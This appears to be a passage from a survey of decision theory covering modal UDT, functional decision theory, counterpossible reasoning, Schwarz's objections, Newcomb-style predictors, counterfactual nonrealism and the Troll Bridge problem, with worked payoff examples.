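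Physical comparisons are still useful when the outcome depends only on the agent's action. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran chose to work with these comparisons because they seemed easier to reason about, and proved an optimality result for a version of UDT that searches only for proofs of limited length. Fallenstein then adapted the result to modal UDT. Suppose PA can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. If we add the true list of actions and their outcomes to PA as an axiom, modal UDT can prove where each of its actions leads, so it gets the best outcome that any agent could get in that problem. A strong enough axiom about the consistency of PA can replace the list.

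This is consistent with the evil problems. Each version of modal UDT fails in the problem designed to punish it. A version with more axioms succeeds there but has an evil problem of its own. Fallenstein also proved that modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival if it can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. This comparison is fairer, because the rival in an evil problem wins by having information that the punished agent lacks.

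The guarantee does not extend to environments that respond to what PA can prove about the agent. Patrick LaVictoire described two of these. The first gives the agent the good outcome if PA proves that it takes action $a$, and the second does so if PA proves that it does not. An agent that always takes $a$ succeeds in the first, and one that never takes it succeeds in the second. But no modal decision theory, meaning one that refers to its environment only inside a □, succeeds in both. If PA were inconsistent, every □ statement would be true, and the agent would do the same thing in both environments. So if PA could prove that the agent acts differently in the two, PA would prove its own consistency. Since every modal decision theory loses to some other agent in at least one of these environments, such a loss is not good evidence of a bad choice.

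The altered 5-and-10 problem also depends on what PA can prove about the agent. Replacing modal UDT with an agent that always takes action 1 changes both the action and which proofs about the agent exist. The physical comparison agrees with the intuition that modal UDT should have taken action 1, whereas Fallenstein's logical test does not. But the \$10 that the new agent receives does not by itself show what modal UDT would have received. To infer that, we again need a logical counterfactual, namely that if modal UDT had taken action 1, PA would still have been unable to prove that modal UDT avoids it.

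## Changing the output of a computation

To find out what modal UDT would have received for taking action 1, an observer has to change what the agent does while leaving other mathematical facts unchanged. The most direct proposal is to treat "this procedure outputs $a$" as a variable, set it, and work out what follows. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose in this way, as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

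The method comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. When Sjölander deletes the equation for an act and sets the act by hand, he cuts the arrows leading into its node. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes it with the symbol "do". If $V$ is the agent's utility and $x$ is what she has observed, causal decision theory recommends

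$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\text{Act}=a),\,x\big).$$

FDT intervenes on a different node. If $P$ stands for the agent's probabilities and $G$ for her graph, it recommends

$$FDT(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(FDT(P,G,x)=a)\big).$$

The expression on the left also appears inside the "do", where it names a node in the graph. For each option $a$, the agent supposes that this node has the value $a$ and calculates her expected utility. Her observation $x$ enters only as the input to the function, whereas CDT conditions on it.

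Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically in separate rooms. Each twin gets \$1,000,000 if both cooperate and \$1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets \$1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT's graph has a node for each twin's act and an arrow from each act to the payoff, but no arrow between the acts. FDT's graph adds a node for the function both twins compute, with an arrow from it to each act. Let $p$ be the probability a causal decision theorist assigns to the other twin cooperating.

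| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sets | her own act | the output of the shared function |
| What happens to the other twin's act | stays as it was | changes to match |
| Value of cooperating | $1{,}000{,}000p$ | 1,000,000 |
| Value of defecting | $1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000$ | 1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the function's node has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction, because the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the payoff depends on the box and the act. Setting the function's output to each option gives the same values as EDT, so the agent takes one box. But FDT does not follow EDT in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion does not model the agent's decision, so the function has no arrow to it. Her risk of cancer is the same whichever output she sets, so she smokes.

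Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between the function and everything that computes it. This relation does not require a common cause. If humans and aliens had independently invented calculators, we could still infer what one calculator would display from what the other displayed for the same calculation. Not every correlation is subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

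*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies FDT to unstable problems, such as the one facing a traveller who keeps changing his mind about where Death will be. If he sets the output of his decision function, he also sets Death's prediction, so leaning towards one city does not make the other look safer.

Like CDT, FDT avoids EDT's division by zero, so an observer who is certain that the function returns X can still write "do(Y)". She then has to decide what the rest of the graph should look like.

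### What else would have to change

When Pearl's method overrides a physical cause, the result usually describes something that could have happened, such as somebody pushing the agent's hand. But a function's output follows from the function's definition and arithmetic, and cutting an arrow in a diagram does not change that. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT therefore needs counterpossibles, and call the lack of a satisfactory account of them its main drawback compared with CDT.

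Suppose an agent's program adds 6,288 and 1,048, then cooperates if the sum is even and defects if it is odd. The sum is 7,336, so it cooperates. A separate machine displays the same sum, and somebody will pay the agent if the display shows an odd number. If the program returned "defect" instead, the sum might still be 7,336, with an error in the program's final step. The display would then show an even number, and nobody would pay the agent. Alternatively, the sum might be odd and the program might follow its usual rule, in which case the display would show an odd number and the agent would collect the money.

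These answers resemble the two accounts of counterfactuals under determinism. We can keep everything up to the last moment and break a rule there, as Lewis does, or keep the rules and change what came before, as Dorr does. Lewis and Dorr both describe possible worlds, but neither answer here does. The notation "do(defect)" also does not specify which answer to use. We choose by deciding whether to draw an arrow from the agent's program to the display.

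Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. She would run through a list of other functions and imitate whichever did best. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled her actual function, $d$. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she has to imagine the predictor responding as if $d$ behaved like some other function $f$, which again means supposing that $d$ returns something it does not.

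They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians are comfortable reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them and allowing for it. Both examples are encouraging for an agent who does not yet know what she will do. The mathematical example is less help to an observer who has already run the program, because he knows its output, whereas nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true.

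Soares and Fallenstein give the example that if P were equal to NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. P being equal to NP roughly means that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The claim about encryption seems true today, and it seems that it would still be true after somebody proved that P and NP are different. So people can apparently make sensible suppositions that contradict known mathematics, though they have no general rule for doing so.

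### Which copies change

In the twin dilemma, FDT changes both programs because they compute the same function. This rule gives a less attractive answer for the two programs that both return Low, a case Soares raised in the comments on *A different angle on UDT*. Call the agent A and the other program $l$. The environment below gives his three answers. It pays 1 if A's output matches $l$'s. If they differ, it pays 3 if A returns Hi, 2 if A returns Med and nothing otherwise.

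| What we change to Hi | A returns | $l$ returns | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Low | Low | 1 |
| only A | Hi | Low | 3 |
| only $l$ | Low | Hi | none |
| both | Hi | Hi | 1 |

If we treat $l$ as a label that the environment uses to recognise the output Low, we should leave it unchanged, and A should have returned Hi. But the same code also lets us treat $l$ as A's twin, in which case we should change it along with A's output, and A would have gained nothing by returning Hi. Soares would like a graph of causes and logical relations to give all three answers, depending on the question, and he doubts that any of them is objectively correct. He says the same about whether a causal decision theorist should cooperate with her copy, which depends on whether one thinks she could change one act without changing the other.

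A programmer might be able to change the output of a computation. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if we can rewrite one agent after somebody has copied it, we should make it defect, because the copy will not change. If we are writing the program that both agents will run, we should make it cooperate. Both are ordinary physical changes to a program. If nobody rewrites anything, someone who asks what the agent "would have got" by defecting has to say which of these changes is the better guide to the answer.

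If we decide to change every copy of the agent's algorithm, we have to find them. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent is supposed to recognise its own algorithm when its opponent's version is written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. The physical world does not come divided into algorithms. Conway's Game of Life, for instance, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and we can build a working computer from them. If a copy of the agent ran on that computer, the rules would still refer only to cells, not to the agent.

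Comparing the text of the programs is too strict, because translating a program changes its text. If we compare only their outputs on the present input, the test is too lenient. A rock with "cooperate" painted on it gives the same output as a cooperating agent, but the agent should not expect the rock's output to change if she defects. Requiring two programs to agree on every possible input would exclude a predictor whose model of the agent is good but imperfect, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs meet that requirement.

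CDT has a milder version of this problem. It also needs a graph that represents the agent's act as a single node, although a detailed description of the agent would contain only transistors or neurons. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat if it chooses an action that takes a lot of computation. A graph that reduces the agent to one node may leave out this overheating. FDT needs such a graph and also a way to separate an algorithm from the machinery that runs it.

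Soares and Fallenstein discuss an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. We can model this by drawing arrows to the opponent's act from the agent's algorithm and from a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies the agent. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, setting the algorithm to cooperate gives an expected payoff of $0.8\times2+0.2\times0=1.6$, and setting it to defect gives $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff as long as the opponent matches the agent more than three quarters of the time.

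The calculation is easy because we know exactly how the opponent uses the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein see no clear way to extend the calculation to algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, or to other agents who rely on a rough model of what the agent will do. A reply to *A different angle on UDT* proposes a network with a node for every logical statement and arrows from the premises of each inference to its conclusion, so that the agent's output would "cause" its consequences. But statements often imply each other, so the arrows form loops, and it is unclear what an intervention means in a network with loops. We could delete some of the arrows to remove the loops, but we would again be deciding by hand what depends on what.

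### Impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren borrowed impossible worlds from Nolan, and these at least allow the counterfactual "if the program had returned Y, the robot would have prospered" to be false.

One can think of an impossible world as a list of statements that need not include everything that follows from them. The list may contain "the program returns Y" and all the axioms of arithmetic, which together imply a contradiction, without containing "the robot is a teapot". A contradiction therefore doesn't make every statement true in that world. The robot can return Y and prosper in some impossible worlds and return Y and perish in others, so "if the robot returned Y, it would prosper" and "if the robot returned Y, it would perish" can have different truth values.

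But the counterfactual depends on the nearest of these worlds, and the semantics does not specify which one is nearest. In one impossible world, the agent's program adds the numbers correctly but returns "defect" anyway, and the display shows 7,336. In another, the sum is odd wherever anyone calculates it. In others, only the display changes, or the twin changes but the predictor does not. Williamson and Sandgren's rule that worlds with fewer impossibilities are closer excludes a world where everything is true, but it does not settle this case because it is unclear how to count the impossibilities. An odd sum could count as one impossibility, as one for every machine that calculates it, or as one for every other fact of arithmetic it conflicts with.

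FDT needs a measure of similarity between impossible worlds under which changing the function's output also changes what the twin and the predictor do, but leaves unrelated mathematics the same. We could define this measure by specifying which facts depend on the function's output, but we were using impossible worlds to find that out.

There is also a dispute over whether such suppositions make sense. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an edited account of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, points to how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the agent reasons this way about her function, she must accept that two-boxing would lead to an empty box, to a full box and to a box containing a round square.

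A defender can reply that impossible suppositions have uses other than proof by contradiction. The claim about P and NP seems to be an example, since nobody who makes it also means to accept that the encryption would have survived.

Schwarz's objection about probability is harder to answer. After supposing that the function returns an output other than its actual one, the agent is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Given the function's definition, those axioms entail that it does not return the supposed output. A probability function that gives the axioms probability 1 must also give their consequences probability 1, so the agent's revised opinions do not form a probability function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT can use a theorem by Joyce that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences, but Schwarz points out that the theorem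 assumes coherent probabilities after a supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios that an agent uses to weigh her options to notes on scratch paper, which may leave out almost everything. This could serve as an answer to Schwarz, though they do not present it as one. A graph with nodes for the function, the twin's act and the payoff can have coherent probabilities after an intervention if it omits the calculation that determines the function's output. Gallow's causal models work in a similar way, since they never contain the act, the laws and the initial conditions together. An observer who adds the program's code and the rules of arithmetic to the graph brings the contradiction back.

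### Schwarz's objections to FDT's advice

Schwarz also thinks FDT gives bad advice. Suppose somebody can ruin the agent by revealing a secret, and demands a dollar to keep quiet. The agent will never face such a demand again. FDT tells her to refuse, because blackmailers who can predict her are unlikely to target someone who refuses. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant when she is already facing the demand.

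In this case the supposition conflicts with what she can see as well as with arithmetic. To evaluate refusing, she sets her function's output to "refuse", and in most of the resulting scenarios nobody blackmails her, so she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT cannot merely be CDT with unusual counterfactuals, since "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true in English. He recommends stating the theory as a view about what would happen if FDT recommended refusing, rather than if she refused.

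The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts \$1,000,000 in one box if she expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 in the other on seeing that both are full. The agent sees that both are full. An agent following CDT or EDT takes everything. An agent following FDT leaves the \$1,000, because if its decision function returned "take both", the \$1,000,000 probably would not be there.

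Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent dying in a desert and will take her to the city only if the driver predicts that she will pay \$1,000 on arrival. These predictions are 99% accurate. Dying is as bad for her as losing \$1,000,000. If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, people who would pay lose \$10,990 on average ($0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000$), while people who would not pay lose \$990,000. Yet under both CDT and EDT, she should keep her money once she reaches the city. Many people think she should pay, and the case has the same structure as the one with the transparent boxes.

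Schwarz accepts that, among purely selfish agents, followers of FDT often do better on average, but he thinks the right test is how well agents do in a given decision problem, however they came to face it. Once the blackmailer has made the demand, the agent who pays a dollar does far better than the one who refuses.

A commenter replies that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent can never receive the demand, so her supposed loss is impossible. Schwarz answers that he meant a very reliable blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Another defender, the LessWrong user dxu, suggests that someone who finds herself refusing may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose behaviour determines what happens to the real one. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The two sides agree about how often each kind of agent loses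 money but disagree about whether to imagine the alternative from before the demand or after it.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though he will be miserable. A causal decision theorist takes his own existence for granted, so he doesn't have children and has a better life.

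The commenter objects that if every generation is certain to make the same choice, this story requires an endless line of ancestors who all had children for the same reason. Schwarz again meant a connection that is less than certain, and he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that version.

FDT's advice here depends on whether the father computed the same function on the same input. He had different memories and a different father. If those differences give him a different input, the formula sets only the son's output, and we need to know whether the father's output changes with it. Schwarz raises this question in general terms. Suppose FDT returns one act for $P_1$ and another for $P_2$. If we imagine it returning a different act for $P_1$, can we hold its answer to $P_2$ fixed? If we can't, an agent may have to choose an act in one problem because of the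 benefits of a different act in another. If we can, a slight difference between twins' situations might be enough for one twin's output to change without the other's.

Schwarz suggests that a designer who wants cooperative agents could give them different values instead. In his version of the twin dilemma, each twin serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. For a twin who cares equally about both sentences, staying silent never increases the total, and it reduces the total from ten years to two if the other is silent too. CDT then recommends silence without any counterpossibles. This does not help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

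### How the prediction works

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that somebody with enough money and flexible ethics could set up a Newcomb problem today. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one box whenever the accuracy $R$ satisfies

$$1{,}000{,}000R>1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000(1-R),$$

or $R>0.5005$. A predictor could achieve this by sorting people into categories, such as philosophy graduates, and recording what members of each category usually do. The participant must not be able to work out the prediction from what she knows about herself. If a philosophy student knows that her subject was the only thing the predictor asked about, and that philosophers nearly always take both boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides.

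Neal recommends taking both boxes in these realistic cases, as CDT does, and FDT may well recommend the same. A predictor who looks only at the participant's degree has no model of the participant's reasoning, so the prediction is more like the smoking lesion than like a twin. Whether FDT and CDT give different recommendations therefore depends on the predictor's method as well as her accuracy.

Sjölander makes a related point with a causal model. He adds a variable $D$ for the decision theory that a person follows. $D$ affects her act, and it may also affect the prediction, because a predictor might notice signs of it in her behaviour. Her act itself does not affect the prediction. Let $x$ be the prize in the transparent box and $z$ the prize that may be in the opaque one. Sjölander asks how well people would do on average if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory. If their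 beliefs about the set-up are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, the average advantage of CDT over EDT is

$$x-z\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. CDT does better only if $\Delta<x/z$. With the usual prizes, this means that $\Delta$ must be below 0.001. If the predictor responds only to things like age and education, which a change of theory would not alter, $\Delta$ is zero and CDT wins by \$1,000.

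Sjölander compares $D$ to the node for the decision algorithm in Levinstein and Soares's graphs, but setting $D$ does not contradict arithmetic, because people can follow different theories. The model compares what would happen if they did, but does not determine what a follower of CDT would have earned if CDT itself had recommended taking one box.

Neal thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of the mind, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. The participant therefore does not know whether she is the real person or the simulation, so Neal argues that CDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor combines several unreliable simulations, she may do best by choosing at random.

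Suppose, for example, that there is one simulation, that she gives a probability of 1/2 to being it, and that she cares about the real participant's winnings even if she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If she is real, it costs her \$1,000. On average, taking one box is better by $0.5\times1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times1{,}000$, or \$499,500.

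This gives the deciding agent a causal reason to take one box, but an observer who knows which participant is real cannot use it. She sees the real participant leave \$1,000 behind, and under CDT taking both boxes would still have been better. The agent's calculation also includes impossible combinations of choices. It varies the agent's own choice while holding the other version's choice fixed, but a perfect simulation and the person it simulates must choose the same way.

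## Treating the unchosen action as unknown

Setting the output of a computation is one way to describe what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Taylor has defended a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there are facts about the actions an agent takes and the observations it gets, but none about where any other action would have led. On this view, before the robot acts, X and Y are both possible only in the sense that the robot doesn't know which it will do.

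An agent that accepts this still has to choose. In *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, Taylor lets it rank its options by material conditionals, provided that it derives them from what it believes before deciding. In the 5-and-10 problem, for example, the agent believes that it runs on a computer C, so that C always outputs whatever the agent chooses. It then reasons as follows:

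1. If I choose the \$10 bill, C outputs "take the \$10".
2. If C outputs "take the \$10", I end up with the \$10 bill.
3. So if I choose the \$10 bill, I get \$10.

By the same steps, the agent concludes that taking the other bill would yield \$5, so it takes the \$10. As with Drescher's agent at the cliff, no step requires the agent to know what it will choose.

In Taylor's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, a second computer C′ starts in the same state as C and receives the same inputs. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. It believes that C′ outputs whatever C outputs, so it derives "if I cooperate, I get 10" and "if I defect, I get 1", and it cooperates. A causal decision theorist defects, as in the earlier versions, because she supposes a change in C alone. Taylor's agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In both problems, it supposes nothing that contradicts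 what it knows.

Once an agent knows that it has cooperated, every conditional that begins "if I defect" is vacuously true. If the agent becomes certain of its action before taking it, the same problem leaves it open to spurious proofs. Taylor adds in a note that her theory needs something like the chicken rule to avoid them.

### A device that defies predictions

Nonrealism therefore works for an agent only while it is ignorant of its own choice. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) explains why an agent in a deterministic world may be unable to end that ignorance by calculating its choice in advance, however well informed it is.

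A simple deterministic box has a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light it will flash, and the box flashes the other one. If we write 0 for red and 1 for green, the box responds to a prediction $p$ with $f(p)=1-p$. A correct prediction would need $p=1-p$, which is false for both 0 and 1. Even a predictor that knew the laws of nature and the whole past, like the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, would be wrong if it had to enter its prediction into the box, unless the box malfunctioned. A bystander who sees the prediction entered can easily predict which light will flash.

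Ismael gives two reasons why even a perfect predictor can't work out what the box will do, although the past and the laws determine it. One is that determinism does not guarantee that anybody inside the world could have the necessary information. In Newtonian physics, any list of past events is compatible with the box flashing either light, because something not on the list could always interfere. To rule this out, one has to add that the list is complete, which nobody can establish by collecting more events. In special relativity, influences from outside the predictor's causal past can always reach the box before it flashes.

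The other reason is that the prediction helps cause the flash. To work out what the box will do, the predictor has to know what it will tell the box, so it has to predict its own prediction. Once it does, it has a reason to change the prediction.

When the agent is a known program, Ismael's point about missing information hardly applies, because the program's code and inputs are enough to determine its output. But a prediction can still affect the choice it predicts. An agent that can treat a forecast of its own choice as a reason to choose differently is in the same position as a predictor facing the box. The chicken rule is designed to make an agent behave this way. An outsider who runs a copy of the agent is like the bystander, as long as the agent doesn't find out the result.

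Interference can also help a predictor, as when we ask it "what answer are you about to display?" and whatever it displays is correct. Here $f(p)=p$, so both values are correct. Ismael compares making a decision to answering this question. The agent will be right about what it decides whichever option it picks, so it is free to pick the one whose consequences it prefers. In this sense a deciding agent can treat X and Y as open without making a mistake about physics.

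The device does not show that self-prediction is always impossible. Someone who knows that she always takes the larger bill can predict that she will take it and then do so, because the prediction gives her no reason to change her mind. The device also gives no protection from the outside view once the choice is over.

### Whether another agent chose well

Taylor identifies a problem with nonrealism: an action can be undetermined from one point of view and determined from another. Suppose an agent takes the \$5 bill. An observer who has only read the rules accepts "if it takes the \$10 bill, it gets \$10" and concludes that the agent chose badly. A second observer, who has also run the agent's program, accepts that conditional but equally accepts "if it takes the \$10 bill, it gets nothing". She therefore can't say whether the agent made a mistake, even though she knows more than the first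 observer.

*Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* gives an example in which only the player's information changes. Two players each choose A or B. They get 10 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 in fact chooses A. Someone tells player 2 one of the following truths:

| What player 2 learns | If she chooses B, player 1 chooses |
|---|---|
| both players will make the same choice | B |
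| player 1 will choose A | A |
| both of the above | no consistent answer |

She chooses A in every case, and the cases differ physically only in what she has heard. But she treats player 1's choice as varying with her own in the first case and as fixed in the second. If she learns both facts, she can infer that she will choose A, so she has nothing left to suppose.

An observer might try to avoid the problem by judging each agent by the conditionals it accepted. This would excuse the agent that takes the \$5 because of a spurious proof, since it had proved that taking the \$10 would get it nothing. She could instead ignore what she knows about the agent's output and use only the rules of the decision problem. That gives the right answer about the two bills, but someone has to decide what she should ignore, and under nonrealism, no fact makes one decision correct.

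The same relativity can lead an agent to reject a policy it would have chosen earlier. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor forecasts whether the agent would hand over \$10 if asked, and then tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks for the \$10. If it lands tails, the agent gets \$1,000,000, but only if the predictor expected it to pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $0.5\times1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times10$, or \$499,995. After seeing heads, Taylor's agent derives "if I pay, I lose \$10" and "if I don't pay, I lose nothing", so it refuses. Taylor later came to prefer the view that a robot would have had different source code if it had done Y, partly because this view seemed likely to remove the inconsistency and make other agents easier to judge.

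In a comment on Taylor's post, a reader argues that the outside view should override the agent's own. The reader says an agent that feels free in a deterministic world is as mistaken as someone who feels like a millionaire but has no money in the bank. Taylor replies that the two views are more like frames of reference in physics, where observers can disagree about how fast something is moving without either being wrong. The reader answers that relativity does not make everything relative, and that determinism is a property of the whole universe. Taylor needs the comparison to show that the observer's conditionals are no better than the agent's, but not to defend the deciding agent, which only has to be ignorant of what it will choose.

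### Actions with probability zero

One fault of the material conditional is that it becomes more probable as its first part becomes less probable. If an agent has a probability of 0.01 of taking the \$10 bill, "if I take the \$10 bill, I get nothing" has a probability of at least 0.99, however sure the agent is that the bill is real. The conditional probability of getting nothing, given that it takes the bill, can still be 0. Conditional probabilities are therefore better for ranking options, and a nonrealist can use them because they express the agent's beliefs and do not depend on facts about unchosen actions.

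But the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio brings back evidential decision theory's division by zero. If the agent becomes certain that it will take the \$5 bill, the expected value of taking the \$10 bill is undefined. Whether the agent ignores options without a value or assigns them an arbitrary low one, it takes the \$5, which confirms its certainty.

Some philosophers regard the gap as a virtue. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes that a decision theory should exclude events the agent considers impossible, a requirement it calls austerity. It favours Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework partly because that framework does not force an agent to consider such events. This is reasonable for an agent deciding what to do, but an observer who asks whether the agent chose well is asking about the events that austerity excludes.

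A common remedy is random exploration. Suppose an agent faces the two bills repeatedly. In 1% of rounds, it ignores its calculations and flips a coin to decide which one to take. Each bill then has a probability of at least 0.005 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent will take the \$10 bill about 50 times by exploration alone, so it will learn that taking it pays \$10. Exploration prevents division by zero and gives the agent experience of actions it would otherwise avoid.

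Exploration has drawbacks. If one of the actions is pressing a button that destroys the world, an agent that keeps exploring will eventually press it. Exploring also shows only how well an action turns out when the agent takes it by chance, and the action may turn out differently when the agent takes it for a reason.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem relies on this difference. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

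In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise takes the stream. Apart from the payoffs, this is the earlier problem in which action 1 was worth 10 only if PA was consistent. By the same argument, PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so the agent takes the stream. Demski doesn't object to this choice, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and the agent cannot prove that it is. The agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, because it reasons as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

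An agent that uses probabilities should be able to treat the explosion as a risk. If it gives the explosion a probability of 0.001, crossing is worth $0.999\times10-0.001\times10$, or 9.98. Demski therefore considers an evidential agent that gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. It follows the chicken rule in the form "if crossing has probability 0, cross", with a matching rule for the stream. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, or the stream if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

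1. Suppose that the agent can prove "if I cross, U = −10". Suppose also that it crosses.
2. If crossing had a positive probability, its conditional expected utility was −10, which is less than the 0 for the stream. So the agent did not cross because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because crossing had probability 0. The troll therefore blew up the bridge, and U = −10.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, then it is true. The agent can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10.

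So the agent gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and takes the stream, regardless of its initial probability that the chicken rule will apply. Even if the explosion were worth only −0.000001, the agent would still give up a likely 10 to avoid it. Changing the rule for ties does not help, because the troll can also punish crossing that results from a tie.

Dropping the chicken rule would allow the ordinary spurious proofs again. Replacing it with random exploration gives the same result as before, because exploration works in much the same way. The chicken rule can be changed into exploration in small steps, first by having the agent take any action whose probability is below some small number $\varepsilon$, and then by having it take each action at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The troll also blows up the bridge when the agent explores, because crossing at random is not crossing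 for a good reason. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 and it crosses anyway, it must have been exploring or following the chicken rule. The bridge explodes in both cases, so the Löbian argument goes through.

Experience does not protect the agent from this argument. Demski says that an exploring agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time, may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. He omits the derivation. An agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs does better if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, because it crosses and keeps getting 10.

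Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion problem. An inconsistency in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion, since it would both lead the agent to cross and cause the explosion. The evidential agent treats crossing as evidence that its own logic is faulty.

One reader argues that the agent's reasoning is sane, because an agent that crosses only after proving that crossing is safe would have to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. This is a good defence of the proof-based agent, but the probabilistic agent can cross without such a proof. Another reader thinks the agent is using the right conditional from the wrong standpoint. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that something has gone wrong and expect an explosion, but the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agrees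 with the diagnosis. In this case, unusually, the outside view supplies an informative conditional, and the agent errs by using it to decide.

Demski illustrates the circularity with chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she reasons that only weak players endanger their queens and that weak players overlook checkmates. She concludes that she would fail to finish the attack, so she rejects the winning move. Demski eventually accepts that a strange move can be evidence that one is playing badly. He still objects to rejecting a move because of later mistakes that one expects only because the move is supposed to be bad.

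The bridge problem may also be unfair. A reader shows that if crossing counts as dumb whenever the agent expects a good result but a bad one is provable, the same argument works against nearly any way of evaluating actions. Demski replies elsewhere that the problem is interesting only if there is a good way to cross. If the troll punishes every reason for crossing, the agent is right not to cross.

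### Demski's basic conditional probabilities

Eisenstat took the problem to support a broad kind of causal decision theory, in which an agent's counterfactuals are a separate set of beliefs. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) compares this approach to probability theory. The axioms of probability do not specify which beliefs are correct, only which combinations of beliefs are coherent. A theory of counterfactuals might do the same. Its one firm rule would be

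$$C(A\mid B)\wedge B\to A,$$

where $C(A\mid B)$ means "if B were so, A would be so". In other words, if B happens, what the agent thought would follow from it must happen too. Like the consistency property in Sjölander's models, this constrains the counterfactual for the realised action and no others.

Such an agent can cross the bridge. Even if it proves that crossing leads to an explosion, it can still hold a separate counterfactual belief that crossing is worth 10. So if it crosses despite that proof, the chicken rule need not be the reason, and the argument for the explosion fails.

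Demski thinks this is too permissive. He says that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, he can offer it a series of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss. That seems to lead back to the evidential agent, which cannot cross. He avoids this by requiring the two kinds of expectation to be equal in fact, without calculating one from the other. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for the stream. If we assume the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, the conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent then crosses because crossing looks good, and the troll leaves the bridge alone. Since the assumption does not lead to an explosion, Löb's theorem does not apply. The agent never finds the proof, and its two expectations remain equal.

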